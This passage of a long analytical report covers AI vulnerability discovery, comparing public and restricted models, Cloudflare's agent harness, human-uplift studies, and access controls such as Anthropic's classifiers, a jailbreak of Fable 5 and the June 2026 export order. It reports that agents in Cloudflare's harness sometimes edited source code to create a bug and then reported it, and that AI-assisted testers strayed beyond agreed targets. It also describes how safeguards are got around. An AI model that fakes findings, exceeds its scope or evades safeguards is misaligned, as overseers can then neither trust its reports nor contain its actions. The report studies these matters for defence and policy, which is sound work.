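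The misses were mostly bad luck. When clearbluejar had Gemma scan the relevant file again, it found the flaw 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed triage in 11 of 14 further tries. Chance could also have affected any result in this section that rests on one run, including Fort's OpenBSD grades.

False alarms were the more persistent problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings, and only one was a real defect (an unrelated one). To reduce them, clearbluejar added a stage that makes the same model trace each finding back to a place where an attacker could reach it, which cut the 30 findings to 5. The real flaw, fed in separately, passed this stage every time. The remaining findings still needed checking by hand, but the stage removed most of the false alarms without changing the model, which is the kind of improvement Fort's thesis predicts.

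### Agents built on public models

Nano-analyzer can only read code. Other people have given publicly available models a full scaffold, with tools and the ability to test their ideas.

Niels Provos had a personal interest in the OpenBSD flaw because he had added the faulty code in November 1998. His *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (2026) describes a workflow in which a coordinating agent decides which specialised agent works next. The coordinator never reads the target's code. It relies on a running journal of what the other agents have tried and learned, which also lets each agent start afresh without losing earlier findings. The specialised agents form a hypothesis by reading the code and must then confirm it by running something.

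In Provos's first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the OpenBSD flaw by reading the code but couldn't prove it, because it couldn't start OpenBSD in its sealed-off environment. Provos then switched to Opus 4.6 and, with some manual steering, got it to reproduce the crash. He already knew the flaw was there, and he pointed the system at the right code.

The later runs are better evidence because the vulnerabilities they found were previously unreported. After Provos improved the instructions and the journal, the workflow found these vulnerabilities, along with other significant bugs, in four widely used open-source projects. In one run he replaced Anthropic's models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and left the rest of the workflow unchanged. GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old memory flaw in a widely used library and built a test that confirmed it. Provos is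 withholding the details while the maintainers work on fixes, so outsiders can't yet check these findings.

Provos's results only partly support his article's subtitle, "Vulnerability discovery is an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". GLM 5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation, while Opus and Sonnet used about 10 million. But GLM 5.1's tokens are cheaper, so an investigation cost roughly $30, about the same as on Sonnet, compared with $150 on Opus. This is an example of the substitution of cheap tokens for intelligence described earlier. However, Provos also writes that "Foundation model quality sets the floor for what orchestration can extract". A smaller model he tried, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, could not run the workflow at all. And to assess how serious GLM 5.1's discovery was, he used Opus 4.7, which he considers stronger for analysis of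 that depth.

Provos thinks this floor is now low enough for open-weight models to clear. GLM 5.1 cleared it, but it ran on Z.AI's own hardware, and he describes running such a workflow on an ordinary workstation as an aspiration. He changed only the model in the workflow, but he gave GLM 5.1 a different library to search, so his run isn't a comparison of the models and doesn't show whether Opus would have found more in that library.

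Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* does compare models on the same targets. Vidoc ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opencode, an open-source coding agent, on five of the cases Anthropic had made public. The model under test first divided a file into chunks (42 for the FreeBSD file). A separate agent then examined each chunk and could look up anything else in the project. Vidoc didn't tell the models which function to look at, which answers part of the objection to AISLE's tests, but it did choose files that it knew contained a flaw.

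| Software | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan (cryptography library) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (cryptography library) | Partial | Partial |

"Partial" means a run produced something useful without finding the actual flaw. On FFmpeg, both models flagged the right part of the code as suspicious but did not identify what was wrong with it. On wolfSSL, the closest run reported a missing check in the right place, but got the check's purpose wrong and so predicted the wrong consequences. A maintainer who fixed only what that run described would have left the actual flaw in place.

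Vidoc concludes that public models "can already achieve much the same results" as Mythos. That overstates its results, since only five of the ten combinations of model and case succeeded, and Vidoc started from flaws that Mythos Preview had already found. Vidoc also doesn't include in its figures how many false positives came with the successes. It has a product to sell too, which its article recommends as the way to turn model output into something a security team can use.

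The OpenBSD row has evidence for both sides. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and GPT-5.4 never did, with the same scaffold and the same file, so the difference came from the model, although with only six runs a split that clean would happen by chance about one time in ten. But Opus 4.6 had missed the same flaw in all eight of Semgrep's attempts with the whole file, so Vidoc's splitting of the file into chunks probably mattered a lot too.

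The replications by Provos and Vidoc support Fort's claim that defenders can find serious old flaws without access to a restricted model, but not the claim, also part of his slogan, that the choice of model hardly matters if the system is good enough. Vidoc used two of the best models on public sale at the time, and Provos found a model that was too weak for his workflow.

### AISLE's record and its sale to Cohere

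AISLE's best evidence comes from its full commercial system, which is much more elaborate than nano-analyzer. On 24 August 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer program curl, wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then scanned curl and sent in 29 reports. Within days, curl's security team had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Stenberg had published the other systems' results before AISLE had any of its own, and curl's maintainers judged AISLE's reports.

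A specialised system found real flaws that the leading labs' tools had missed. The six-to-nil score exaggerates the difference, because whoever searches last is credited only with flaws the others missed. Earlier in the year the order was reversed, and a Mythos scan found one genuine vulnerability in curl after AISLE had reported several.

It is also unclear how much of AISLE's success comes from its system rather than the models inside it. Fort doesn't name the models behind the curl findings. In his June essay, he wrote that AISLE can run on widely available or open-source-derived models that security professionals have "fine-tuned", meaning trained further for the task. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so some of what AISLE credits to its system may be an improvement in the model. Running Mythos and then a cheap model inside AISLE's full system would help separate the two, but Fort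 has published no such test.

AISLE profits when customers believe that the system matters more than the model, but its new owner, Cohere, sells models. Cohere announced the planned purchase on 15 October. It did not immediately disclose the price (Deschamps, 2026, *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*). When it completed the purchase in November, Cohere announced that Fort would lead its AI security research and join its core work on training models.

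The deal could mean that AISLE needed a model of its own, but it could equally mean that Cohere needed a system, and start-ups also sell themselves for many unrelated reasons. Cohere's stated aim is to offer AI that governments and companies can run under their own control, which is close to what Fort had already been recommending. The deal does suggest that both companies expect a model and a security system to be worth more together than apart, as they would be if the two are complements.

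Fort published the April experiments six months before Cohere announced the deal, so the deal has no bearing on them. It affects how much weight to give AISLE's future statements about which models work best, because AISLE's owner now sells some of those models. Cohere is building a new security business, Cohere Cyber, around AISLE. If that business keeps using other companies' models whenever they outperform Cohere's, it will be following Fort's advice to choose the best model for each task.

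## The view that security expertise and context decide

The software in a system like AISLE's is easy to copy. Nano-analyzer is about 1,700 lines of code that anyone can download, so clearbluejar was able to run it on other models. It takes much longer to learn where flaws tend to be, what counts as one, and how to get a maintainer to read a report about it. Some people in the field think the advantage comes from this knowledge, together with information about the target that outsiders can't get. Fort largely agrees, and in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* ranks the security knowledge, engineering and persistence that a company adds above the models themselves.

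### Cloudflare's harness

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites and sells them protection from attack, has described a system built this way in detail. In 2025 it simply pointed a general coding agent at its own code and asked it to find vulnerabilities. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) estimates that one such session on 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker could target. After that, the model runs out of room for more text and may start to lose its earlier findings.

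Cloudflare's engineers wrote about 450 lines of instructions for a security audit, which they call a "skill", and adjusted the wording until the skill found real bugs. According to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), it took them about six weeks to go from the first run of the skill to a system that could scan 128 code repositories. They describe turning the skill into that system as mostly mechanical.

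The system has eight stages. If Cloudflare ran it on Parcel, the invented file-sharing program, it would work roughly as follows.

1. **Reconnaissance.** Agents read the code and write a document on how to build Parcel, where data from strangers comes in, and which parts of the program trust which. They also draw up the first list of tasks. Cloudflare's specialists supplied about ten classes of attack to consider, and the agents can add others that suit the program.
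2. **Hunting.** Each task pairs one class of attack with one place, such as memory errors in the import feature. About fifty agents work at once and can compile and run pieces of the code. Before an agent can file a finding, it has to state who the attacker is and what boundary the flaw lets them cross. This rule gets rid of empty reports, such as one warning that people with permission to change a database can change it.
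3. **Validation.** Ordinary code checks that the files named in the finding exist. A separate agent, which can't file findings of its own, then tries to disprove it. Every confirmed finding needs a test that runs on the original program, because agents sometimes edited the source code to make an exploit work and then reported the bug they had just created.
4. **Filling gaps.** The system keeps a grid of program areas and attack classes, and sends agents back to the cells they covered thinly. Without this, models drift towards the kinds of flaw they have already found.
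5. **Removing duplicates.** If three agents reach Parcel's copying function by different routes, the system merges their findings, since one length check would fix them all.
6. **Tracing.** If the copying function belonged to a shared library, an agent would go through every program that uses the library and check whether data from outside can reach the flaw. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage.
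7. **Feedback.** Programs in which outsiders can reach the flaw become new targets. The system also rewrites waiting instructions after failed or shallow runs.
8. **Reporting.** A plain script, with no model involved, turns the results into a readable report.

Specialists contribute their knowledge mainly through the attack classes, the rule about naming an attacker, and the standard of proof. Cloudflare says "the real value lives in the prompts themselves", because the attacker scenarios, bug classes and warning signs in the first skill have barely changed while the company rebuilt everything around them. It also expects to keep swapping models, since different models find different shares of the bugs.

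This is the builders' own judgement, and they don't report how the system performs without the specialist content. Some of their experience is evidence against it. They say quality improved most when they gave the hunting agents a sealed-off environment for crashing programs, which is a tool rather than security knowledge. The specialists' instincts were also sometimes wrong. They connected Semgrep's scanner to the system, and the hunting agents didn't use it once in a month.

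Cloudflare has better evidence about context. It says validation used to reject 40% of findings and now rejects 11%, and it attributes the drop to better background information from the reconnaissance stage. But Cloudflare changes the system constantly, so other improvements may have contributed.

### What the right context does

clearbluejar's test of nano-analyzer, described in the previous section, helps to show which part of the work context improves. Both small models confirmed the famous FreeBSD flaw when they were given only the file that contains it, but the first scans of the whole 20,000-line subsystem missed it. The natural explanation was that such models only work when a person has already narrowed the search for them, and at first clearbluejar thought they weren't up to the real task.

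Repeat runs changed clearbluejar's mind. Nano-analyzer scans one file at a time, so widening the search hardly changes the model's input when it reaches the vulnerable file. A wider search does produce more false alarms, because each extra file can trigger one. Scanning the subsystem produced 157 candidate flaws with one model and 173 with the other.

The stage that clearbluejar added to deal with this supplies context by making the model look up which code calls the suspicious function and check whether an outsider controls the length or the operating system sets it. In Parcel, this information separates the harmless upload page from the dangerous import feature. The new stage cut GPT-OSS-20b's findings from 21 to 4, much as it had cut Gemma's. The models could already do these checks, but knowing to ask for them took expertise.

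Good context may matter less to the strongest models. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two small programs in compiled form, without the source code. Normally each model had to fetch pieces of the program through an analysis tool. When the researchers supplied richer versions of the code, such as the complete program translated back into something readable, the open-weight models improved substantially, but the researchers detected no significant change in the leading closed ones. (With five runs per condition, they could easily have missed a small gain.)

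This suggests that curated context can partly substitute for a strong model, and that it will help less as models improve. But these programs were small. Of 4,000 real programs, 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the type, had translated code too long for even a model with a million-token context window to read at once. For those, someone or something still has to choose what the model reads.

### What outsiders lack

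Anyone with FreeBSD's public code could assemble the context in clearbluejar's test. Cloudflare has a second system for deciding what to do with findings, which relies on information that only the company has. Its agent searches the internal wiki, engineers' tickets, the history of code changes and the settings of live services to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in practice and to find out who is responsible for the code.

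By June 2026 the eight-stage system had produced 20,799 candidate flaws, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another scanner brought the total to 13,841. The second system then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code, which left 7,245 for engineers to deal with. Software did most of this filtering, so people have not confirmed that all 7,245 are real flaws.

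People also supply context on request. When an agent lacks something, such as a copy of the production settings or a particular operating system to test on, it adds the item to a "wishlist". Agents have written to this list 25,472 times, more often than they have used any other tool in the system.

An outside attacker with a better model would still have to guess at much of the private code, the network layout, and which past incidents left something only partly repaired. That favours defenders until an attacker breaks in and can read the internal wiki too. Attackers may also benefit from context that others leave behind. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, saw one model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had made against the same target.

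### Maintainers' trust

Companies can repair their own code, but someone who finds a flaw in open-source software needs its maintainers to read the report and accept a fix. AISLE has done this unusually well. It found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities in three OpenSSL security releases between September 2025 and April 2026, including all 12 in the January release. OpenSSL adopted AISLE's own fixes for ten of them. Tomáš Mráz, chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, praised "the high quality of the reports", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. The Foundation's seven engineers now use AISLE to check changes before release.

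The record on curl is similar. AISLE found 6 of the 18 vulnerabilities in the June 2026 release, while the next most successful AI-powered organisation found 3. But Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AISLE and two other AI products, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had together led to 200 to 300 bug fixes before Mythos scanned the code.

Trust is valuable because maintainers have so little time. curl stopped paying outsiders for vulnerability reports, but it uses AISLE internally. curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest, as Stenberg announced on his blog. Anyone who found a flaw in curl during the closure had to wait until 3 August to report it, whichever model they used.

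But AISLE seems to have earned this trust by finding good bugs, so trust can't explain why it found them. The Foundation adopted AISLE's tool only after the January release. AISLE's specialists also weren't the only ones who could find such flaws. Other groups independently reported three of AISLE's five April vulnerabilities, including one that Anthropic reported 63 days after AISLE did. And maintainers' trust helps only people who want a flaw fixed, so it gives attackers no advantage.

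### How much AI helps novices and experts

If expertise decides who has the advantage, novices with AI should still do worse than experts with AI. Studies have produced conflicting results on this, partly because AI systems changed so much from one study to the next.

The earliest results suggested that AI was closing the gap between novices and experts. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied 24 novices and 24 experts at reverse engineering, the work of figuring out what a program does without its source code. Each participant analysed two small programs, one with a language model's help and one without. The help raised novices' rate of comprehension by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained little, and the model sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities. The researchers recruited participants in 2024 and 2025, so the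 models they used are now old.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, covering whole attacks, that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. The researchers randomly assigned 157 participants to work with or without AI models from 2025. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically skilled participants. But most differences in the trial were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

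In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 participants through a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest. The more expert participants wrote prompts with more technical detail and got better results. Novices left out context, and some repeated the same question hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues concluded that poor prompting held teams back more often than limits in the models' reasoning did. When they ran AI agents on the same challenges with no human help, the best agent beat all but one of the human teams, for $96 in model fees.

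Results from the training company Hack The Box show a clearer advantage for experts. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents in one of its competitions with 958 that didn't. Mitchell (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and worse results for less-skilled ones in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*. This was not a randomised trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

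The strongest evidence against the importance of expertise is RAND's follow-up to its trial. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and people helped only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, technically skilled people with a chatbot and eight hours had failed at some of these challenges. So in less than a year, the user's expertise went from insufficient to unnecessary for attacks of this kind, on passive targets with known weaknesses.

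Professional testers have a more open-ended job, since nobody tells them what there is to find. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to attack a test network from the outside and report whatever flaws they could demonstrate. They paired participants by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to work with Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They also ran the same agent once without human guidance.

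| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found flaws on internal machines | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

The unguided agent scored higher than the average person who used it, so human guidance did not raise the typical score. People seem to have helped by suggesting where to look next. The unguided agent kept working on one website, where it found many flaws but no way into the internal network. A participant whose agent had stalled on the same site redirected it to another, and the agent later got into the network. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but found a way in after the participant told it to search more widely. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

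Yu and colleagues ran the unguided agent only once, which isn't enough to show that it needed a person's guidance. If the unguided agent had the same 65% chance of getting inside as the guided agents, a single run would fail about a third of the time. The study also compared people with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the person guiding the agent has to be an expert.

The results of the people who worked without AI are better evidence for human skill. One of them got the highest score in the study, and as a group they found 11 serious flaws that nobody with AI found. They were also more likely to stay within the agreed targets. Only 2 of the 20 people without AI tested other machines, compared with 15 of the 20 with AI.

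### Whether expertise stays scarce

Security expertise gives less of an advantage once it is built into tools that anyone can download. Cloudflare published its original skill in June with only light editing, so if the value is in the prompts, the company gave much of it away. Visa released its own harness in July, built on what it had learned from Project Glasswing, according to ndurner (2026), who keeps a running account of such tools. In *Mythos*, O'Connor and Roccia point to Raptor, an open-source project that turns an ordinary coding agent into a security researcher. They also describe a team that put a mid-tier open-weight model in a specialised harness and found ten new flaws in Google's Chrome browser. That result shows how much a well-designed harness can add, and that the design didn't have to come from a leading AI company.

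Each announced fix also spreads some knowledge. Stenberg writes that as soon as curl announces one, "an army of AI-using researchers" searches for similar mistakes. The fix shows them what kind of mistake curl's programmers tend to make, so they don't need to know that in advance.

Models also pick up expertise in training. Doria and colleagues gave their models a description of the challenge but no strategy for analysing the programs, yet GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 came within one point of the best human analysts on a seven-point scale. A security firm can also train a model on its own knowledge and keep that knowledge private. AISLE does so with its fine-tuned open-source models, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. Competitors can't copy that knowledge as they could a published prompt.

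An outsider won't get Cloudflare's tickets or the settings of its live services from published harnesses or general training. This kind of context is likely to stay scarce, but every company has it for its own systems. It therefore gives defenders an advantage over outsiders but doesn't give one security firm much advantage over another. Using it may not require a specialist either, since Cloudflare's agent searches the wiki by itself.

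Expertise may remain an advantage longest on the most heavily studied code. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's abilities in vulnerability research, concludes that by November agents had found and confirmed real flaws with expert correctness and no human intervention, using models at every level of access, including open-weight ones. On code that people had audited for years, it credits this only to models that developers offer to selected partners. But OpenSSL is such code, and its January release, which fixed the twelve flaws AISLE found, came out more than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fort says AISLE's system found them autonomously. If he is right, specialists had already built a system that could do this with models anyone could get, while firms without such specialists had to wait for a better model and for permission to use it.

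## Restricting access to models: how it is done and the case for and against

The companies that own the best models decide who gets access to them, though for 18 days in June 2026 the US government overruled one of these companies. Restrictions take several forms, and each stops different people. For example, an identity check keeps out an anonymous criminal but doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service that steals the model.

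### Vetted programmes

The simplest restriction is a list of approved users. Project Glasswing began with eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in usage credits. At the launch price, and counting input only, the full $100 million would pay for about 80,000 passes over a program the size of Parcel. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations were to join in June if each met the company's requirements.

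OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, is less exclusive. It gives specially tuned models to vetted security vendors, other organisations and independent researchers (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy). OpenAI also restricts particular abilities of models it sells to everyone. Before it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

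A list of approved users keeps out people who cannot or will not prove who they are, including most criminals. It can't stop an intruder who has taken over an approved organisation's account, and every new member adds another account to protect.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Glasswing partners and a few other approved users Mythos, which had some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic still offers both, now as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

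This lets Anthropic sell the model's general abilities to everyone while restricting access to its most dangerous ones. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

The difference between the versions depends largely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic has published the categories it used for Fable 5. Applied to Parcel, they would work roughly like this:

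| Request | Anthropic's category | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing length check | Benign | Allow |
| Look for flaws that other available models can find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Look for flaws that no other available model can find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Build a working exploit | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Write ransomware for Parcel servers | Prohibited | Block |

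Anthropic may allow or block the same search depending on how well hidden the flaw is. It reasons that if other models can already find a flaw, letting Fable find it helps defenders and gives attackers nothing new. But a classifier can't easily predict how hard a flaw will be to find, and the boundary changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only harmless help, but the classifiers also block reasonable requests from defenders. A less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions. That figure is a poor guide to how often it happens to security teams, because most sessions have nothing to do with security.

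Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. It tries to make jailbreaks narrow in scope or hard to produce, and monitors use so that it can shut down those that work. To support this monitoring, it keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, which it admits hurts its dealings with them. Forrester cautions that safety monitoring now comes close to making customers' use potentially visible to government.

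Classifiers and monitoring stop casual misuse and slow down skilled attackers, but they only work reliably on closed-weight models.

### Identity checks, stolen weights and tools

Much of what Fable refuses is everyday work for professional testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. The request alone often doesn't show whether the owner has agreed. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking this work on Fable until it has better ways to limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

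Anyone who stole a model's weights would escape all of these controls, and the developer could not withdraw the model afterwards. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that reserving a powerful model for selected defenders makes it a more attractive target. Its security then depends on the developer, its contractors, and every partner with access. They also warn of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. This requires only access to the stronger model, so protecting the weights does not prevent it.

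Limits on scaffolds and tools are the weakest kind of restriction, because so many of the tools are already public. Cloudflare and Visa have released harnesses, and Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, lists a Cisco specification for building one and a code-scanning agent from the bank Capital One. A company can keep its best scaffold private, as AISLE does, but others can still write their own. Cisco has partly restricted access to Antares, a family of small open-weight models that look for flaws, by releasing it for verified defenders. Cisco can check who downloads the models, but it can't control the copies.

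### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department issued it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a company that a particular export requires a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models and model access unprecedented.

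The letter took effect as soon as Anthropic received it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. American companies that were using Mythos 5 for defence therefore lost access too, although the order was about foreigners. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government did not make the letter public (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*), but Reuters obtained a copy. Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one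 case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, since nobody can yet prevent all narrow jailbreaks. It then ran its own tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

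These tests come from the company that wanted the order lifted. If the results are accurate, the jailbreak gave foreign intelligence services nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The government could reply that the first jailbreak someone reports is unlikely to be the worst, and that a pause gave it time to find out whether there were worse ones.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks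 harmless programming requests more often. When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners.

That letter ended the licence requirement, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models. The government kept some influence after the order was withdrawn. Anthropic promised it early access to important new models and their safeguards, and Aspen Digital cites reports that OpenAI agreed in late June to a controlled release of GPT-5.6 until government testers had cleared it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) raises the question of whether the US can legally dictate who uses an AI system at all, which the withdrawal left unanswered. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

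Anthropic has also drafted a scale for judging jailbreaks and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and considers how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores 0, whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today scores 0 because every scanner detects it.

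That jailbreak would probably also score 0, going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. Anthropic benefits from a rule that would have kept its product on sale. Still, comparing a jailbreak with what attackers can already do seems the right way to tell whether blocking it will stop anyone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December

A developer can also restrict access to what its models have discovered. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat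 to the public and did not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk, whereas the weaknesses announced in December are in cryptography that people rely on now.

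A mathematical weakness also takes longer to fix than a bug like Parcel's, because everyone who uses the weak algorithm has to switch to another one. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years, and now aim to finish it in the first half of 2027. Even after a switch, messages that an adversary has already copied would remain exposed. Okeke (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude safeguards explained* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are storing encrypted data, hoping to unlock it later. These are good reasons to withhold a method for longer than an ordinary software flaw.

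Anthropic went further on 8 December, when its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* banned customers from using Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that keep it secure. The ban includes older schemes still in use, and new safeguards enforce it on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*, connects the ban to the joint statement, in which both companies had promised to stop their models from helping with such attacks.

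Unlike most of Anthropic's other cyber restrictions, the ban applies even to security professionals vetted through the company's Cyber Verification Program. Customers can still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code. Anthropic expects the new safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 Opus sessions, but the people affected will mostly be specialists, for whom the loss could be large. The company concedes that the safeguards may block legitimate work on new cryptography, number theory and the theory of computation.

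The joint statement includes an argument against such a ban, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. It adds that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release for this reason, but an outside cryptographer can no longer use Claude to do the same. The ban therefore allows more time for the switch to new standards by reducing the number of honest people looking for further weaknesses. That trade-off is reasonable only if adversaries have no comparable model, and the statement warns that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

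### The case for a head start

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt use the term "differential access" for the general strategy of shaping who can use models with strong cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They don't expect to keep the abilities away from attackers permanently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, and they cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones.

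The argument for giving defenders a new model early is that attackers would benefit first if everyone got it on the same day. Criminals and hostile states have direct financial or strategic reasons to use it, and little to hold them back. Many defenders lack the money, the expertise or the confidence in AI to adopt it quickly. Hospitals and utilities also run systems that have to work all day, so even installing a patch is disruptive.

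Suppose a Glasswing partner finds Parcel's flaw today, and attackers get an equally good model in five months. If the maintainers take one month to release a fix and a customer takes two more to install it, the customer is protected two months before attackers get the model. A hospital that needs eight months to install the fix is still exposed at that point, and the published fix could leave it worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

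Available figures suggest that a head start of a few months gives many organisations enough time to fix flaws. Aspen Digital puts the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities at 43 days, though half take longer. It also puts the average gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation at less than a day. A head start therefore protects organisations much more while a flaw is secret than after its fix is public.

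The developers, which sell the models they want defenders to use, make the same case. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an open letter urging organisations to use the "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think the developers' own programmes are inadequate. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear to be less involved than large technology companies, and developers can't see the classified intelligence that would show which systems most need protection. Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they compare relying on it to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. They want the government to negotiate access to both the best models and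 cheaper ones for priority defenders. They also want agencies to use AI to repair the government's own software, which Glasswing does not cover.

### The case against restriction

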